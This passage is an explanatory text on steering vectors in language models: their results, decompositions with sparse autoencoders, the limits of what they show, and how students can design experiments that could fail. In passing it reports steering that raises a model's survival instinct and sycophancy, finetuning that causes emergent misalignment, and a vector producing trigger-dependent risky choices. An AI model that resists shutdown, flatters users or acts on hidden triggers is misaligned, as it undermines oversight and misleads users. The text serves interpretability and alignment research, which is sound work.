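where n is the number of questions and a(qᵢ, …) is the residual stream at a chosen layer for question qᵢ with that answer. Panickssery and colleagues added v at every token after the user's prompt, instead of at the front. They tested seven behaviours in two chat models from the Llama 2 family. The best layer was about 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one.

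The table gives some of the results for the larger model at layer 13. Each number is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, on 50 questions not used to make the vector.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
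| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of these effects are large and run in both directions. The exception is sycophancy, where adding the vector slightly reduced sycophantic answers. In open-ended conversation, however, the vector did make the smaller model more sycophantic, and it praised a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert.

Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did little damage to general knowledge. The larger model scored 0.63 on a standard test without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But the questions had only two options, so guessing would score 0.50, and a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over chance.

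### Breaking the vectors into parts

Averaging reduces the irrelevant material in a vector but doesn't show what that material is. A sparse autoencoder can help identify it. This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on GPT-2 XL and used them to decompose two of the original steering vectors. Their dictionaries had 131,072 features, of which about 60 were active at a time.

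GPT-2 XL splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger". The most active feature on "ger" clearly stood for anger, although it made up only 16% of the total feature activity there. Conmy and Nanda added this feature alone, at one token of "I think you're", and it produced more angry completions than the full anger vector for the same loss of accuracy on ordinary text. Most of the full vector was therefore unnecessary, and some of it was probably harmful.

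The results for the wedding vector were messier. The autoencoder found many recognisable features in "I talk about weddings constantly", including several with nearly the same meaning. But a vector built from only the relevant-looking features steered worse than the original. Steering improved drastically when Conmy and Nanda also subtracted three to five features found at the last word of the contrasting prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They could not explain why those features mattered so much.

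Removing parts of the original vector worked better. Two of its features represented only the spaces that padded the shorter prompt, and removing them improved the steering and got rid of the stray double spaces in the completions. So the padding in step 1 of the method caused those double spaces, and a student who repeats the wedding experiment can look for them.

These comparisons count topic words, so a completion can succeed without making much sense. The autoencoders were also not very good, since most of their features never became active. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* later extended the approach to a newer model, Phi-3 Mini, where it found several abstract refusal features and steered the model with combinations of them. The DeepMind team became less optimistic and titled its next update *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising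 SAE Research*.

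## What a successful steering experiment does and does not show

A student who makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings by adding a steering vector has shown that the vector changes the model's output. Two further claims each need their own evidence: that the model itself uses this direction when it writes about weddings, and that it represents weddings linearly in general.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
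|---|---|
| Adding the vector changes the output as intended | It works on new prompts, and better than random vectors of the same length |
| The model uses the direction in its ordinary computation | A probe can read the concept along it in unsteered text, and removing it weakens the behaviour |
| The model represents the concept linearly in general | The same direction works across new topics, formats and strengths |

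A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. To remove a direction v of length one from an activation x, researchers subtract x's component along v, which gives x − (x·v)v.

Northeastern University's course lists effective steering vectors among the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. They are some evidence, because the hypothesis predicts that steering should work, but steering can also succeed for other reasons.

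### Why many different vectors can steer equally well

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, x and y, and its score for cheerful text is 3x + 4y.

| Vector added | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 |
| (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 |

The first three vectors all steer the model. Adding (4, −3) to any of them, or subtracting it, doesn't change that vector's effect on the score. So (5, −3) and (−3, 3) both raise the score by 3, as (1, 0) does, even though (−3, 3) points largely away from (1, 0).

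Suppose that in ordinary text x is 1 for cheerful passages and 0 for others, while y is always 0. The model then relies on x alone, yet adding (0, 1) steers it better than adding (1, 0). Steering measures which directions the output responds to, including those that ordinary text never activates. Removing the y direction would show that the model doesn't rely on it in ordinary text, because y is already 0 there and the output wouldn't change.

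Real models are not linear, but any smooth function f responds almost linearly to a small enough push:

f(x + c·v) ≈ f(x) + c(g·v)

where g lists how strongly f responds to each number in x. A small dose of almost any vector therefore changes a score in proportion to the coefficient, whether or not the model represents the concept linearly. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that most tests of the linear representation hypothesis support only this local linearity, while the hypothesis makes a global claim.

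The argument about small pushes doesn't explain the GPT-2 XL results, where the steering vector can be much larger than the original residual stream. But a push that large also moves the model far from its usual states, so the results provide little evidence about what the model normally does.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves the general version of the two-number example. If moving the activations along some direction doesn't change the output, adding any amount of that direction to a steering vector gives a new vector with the same effect, at least for small pushes. With a single score and 4,096 activations, there are 4,095 independent directions of this kind. It is much less certain that any direction leaves every possible output unchanged on every prompt, so an experimenter who measures more of the output can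 rule out more vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their proof. They steered two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, towards five traits such as formality, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector barely changed the trait scores. But the random vectors had a length of only one. When they made the random vector as long as the steering vector, it shifted the smaller model's raw next-word scores about as much as steering did (40.9 against 43.7 for formality). They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in the larger model, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but gave similar results, which would also happen if both vectors did very little.

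### A direction can pass the tests without being in use

Probing and removing a direction rule out many mistakes, but not all. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output is x. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third contributes.

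Consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two values. When x is 5, the hidden values are (5, 0, 5), and v does well on every test:

- Reading: the component along v is 5/√2, and it is always proportional to x, so a probe can recover x perfectly.
- Adding: v raises the output by 2/√2, or about 1.41.
- Removing: the hidden values become (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to −5 + 5 = 0.

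The first value correlates with x and the second influences the output, but neither carries x to the output when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something over, so the right next word is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction inside a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. They then patched the direction by replacing its value with the one from a sentence with the names in the other order. This cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%.

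The effect of a direction in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. This is reassuring for the ARENA exercises, which add their vectors to the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third hidden value in the tiny network, which carries x. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output left only a fifth of the effect, so the genuine direction also fails the test. They also report that the direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They would welcome a well-supported case as a discovery about the model's latent structure.

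The reply shows that this test alone cannot settle the matter. It does not show that if a direction influences the output, the model ordinarily uses that direction. In the tiny network, the second value is zero for every input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, check a learned direction by comparing the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. If the direction moves the output further than the whole state does, the rest of the state must have been pushing the output in the opposite direction. In a film-review task on a small Qwen model, a direction trained for a large effect moved the output three times as far as the whole state did. Across their experiments, changing only the training objective removed most of the excess.

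Tanyel and Ayvaz studied patching, so their numbers do not apply to steering. But their theory suggests that a difference between averages, the kind of vector ARENA students make in GPT-2 XL, is less prone to this excess than a direction trained to maximize its effect.

### The case for the stronger reading

Some steering effects are too structured to be explained by a vector that happened to raise one output score. One antonym vector gives GPT-J a different correct answer for each word, and random vectors did not make GPT-2 XL's text angry. Transfer between settings is also hard to explain by quirks of the original prompts. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes research by Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha on models that predict variable types in code. Renaming a variable could make a model predict the wrong type, and a steering vector could restore the right one.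 The vectors outperformed random ones, and vectors made from Python code also corrected errors in TypeScript.

Agreement between independent methods is even stronger evidence that a model uses a direction. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues trained one residual-stream direction on the model's answers. They calculated a second from the attention heads that copy the names, by finding the change that would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. The two directions were very similar, and patching either one reversed the model's preference on average. Because the second calculation relied on a known mechanism, this is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

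Research on emergent misalignment has also tested both adding and removing a direction. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour in a model finetuned (trained further) on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time after finetuning on bad medical advice. It computed the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers at each of 48 layers. Adding these directions to the original chat model made it misaligned. Soligo (2025) reports that removing the direction re-aligned misaligned models, and that models finetuned on different data had learned the same direction.

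Other experiments complicate the claim that misalignment involves a single direction. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* finetuned one layer of a larger Qwen model and extracted steering vectors from the change, which only partly reproduced the finetuned model's behaviour. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* exchanged vectors between two groups' models and found them 57–64% effective one way but only 12–15% the other. Misalignment may therefore involve several directions, and different training data may favour different ones.

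Steering vectors can also explain some of what finetuning does. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where a finetuned model applies its training to quite different questions. For example, a model trained only on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities can then name the city. They finetuned single layers of Gemma 3 12B and found that finetuning usually amounted to adding nearly the same vector, or a multiple of it, whatever the text. Vectors trained from scratch produced the same kind of generalisation. One vector extracted from a model finetuned to make safe choices was most similar to words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

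Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept and that finetuning finds a vector that activates it. This is plausible, but the vector is not unique. Training runs that differed only in their random seed produced noticeably different vectors. The obvious candidate, the activations for the real concept minus those for its codename, differed from these vectors but also worked well in early layers.

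A steering vector doesn't have to represent a fixed preference, even if the same vector is added every time. In another task, the model had to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and adding a single constant vector made it do this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Preliminary evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so its effect depends on whether the trigger is present.

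### How reliable steering is

Average results can hide the fact that steering works on some inputs and has the opposite effect on others. If a vector raises a score by 3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 1. Tan and colleagues tested for this by applying contrastive activation addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets in two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each question, they varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with it. Every behaviour had some questions on which the vector had the opposite effect, and for several behaviours these made up almost half.

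Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that "A" and "B" marked the target answer equally often, but some vectors still worked much better when the target was one particular letter. A vector for accepting correction, for instance, worked better when the target was "B". Such a vector may partly encode the format of the question.

Other results were more encouraging. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.69 in the larger one. The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. This may be because the two models represent the same concepts in similar ways, or because both respond to the same accidental cues in the datasets.

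Later research has tried to explain the failures. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of example are well separated, but this is only a correlation. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can encode a concept nonlinearly, and steering with the difference between averages then fails. A failed steering experiment is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

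Some side effects may be unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues from the fact that a space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts, some must overlap. In two dimensions, for example, a concept at (0.71, 0.71) overlaps with those at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding it raises both by 0.71.

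Even a reliable vector may be less useful than a sentence of instructions. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring 500 concepts into their answers. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

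| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best finetuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly outperformed steering, and its lead was greater with the larger model. The prompts were a strong baseline because another language model wrote them. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. These labels often describe particular words, so the scores may not apply to broader traits such as honesty.

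The last row matters most for the question of representation. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any other method, but their directions were nearly useless for steering. Later layers may not respond to a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Reading and steering therefore test different things, so an experiment on one cannot replace an experiment on the other.

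### Designing an experiment that could fail

A student who tries every layer and a dozen coefficients, and then shows the best completion, will nearly always have something to show. A better experiment takes a few more steps:

1. Choose the layer, token position and coefficient on one set of prompts, then fix them before testing on another. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues chose among 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the other half.
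2. Compare the vector with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. For a random vector u, the matched control is u·‖v‖/‖u‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Shuffling the labels on the contrasting prompts and rescaling the resulting vector gives a harder control, because it stays closer to the directions in which activations really vary.
3. Report the result for each held-out prompt, including how many moved the wrong way, as well as the average.
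4. Score coherence alongside the intended effect, ideally with a rater who doesn't know which outputs are steered.
5. Give the unsteered model a plain instruction, such as "Write about weddings", and score its output in the same way.

Passing these tests supports the claim that the vector steers the model. The claim that the model uses the direction also requires removing it from unsteered runs and comparing the effect with that of removing random directions. The claim that the representation is linear in general requires testing the same vector in quite different settings, such as open-ended questions if the vector came from multiple-choice ones.

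For the project in Northeastern's course, students make a vector from 10 to 20 pairs of prompts, test it on at least five examples in both directions and at several strengths, and look for side effects. The instructions do not include a random-vector control.

In ARENA's 2026 exercises on emergent misalignment, students work with small misaligned models and write autoraters, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In one exercise, they also have to explain mechanistically why a steering experiment failed. This is good practice because different causes of failure call for different checks. A larger coefficient should help if the vector is too weak, and a smaller one should help if the vector is so strong that the text becomes incoherent. If the direction is wrong, increasing the coefficient may make the text incoherent before the intended behaviour appears.

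Another set of exercises begins with the assistant axis, a direction that accounts for much of the difference between assistant-like personas and more fantastical ones. Students steer along it to make a model drift out of its usual persona. They then implement activation capping, which limits movement along the axis and can prevent drift without harming the model's abilities. If capping stops drift that arises in ordinary conversation, that is better evidence that the direction influences the model's normal behavior than changing the persona by adding a vector.

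In the second half of that set, students build vectors for personas. They write contrasting prompts, have an autorater score the responses, and filter the responses for coherence and fit with the persona. Without the coherence filter, garbled responses could end up on one side of the comparison, so the vector would partly encode garbled text. The filter applies only to the responses used to build the vector, so students still need to score the steered output separately.
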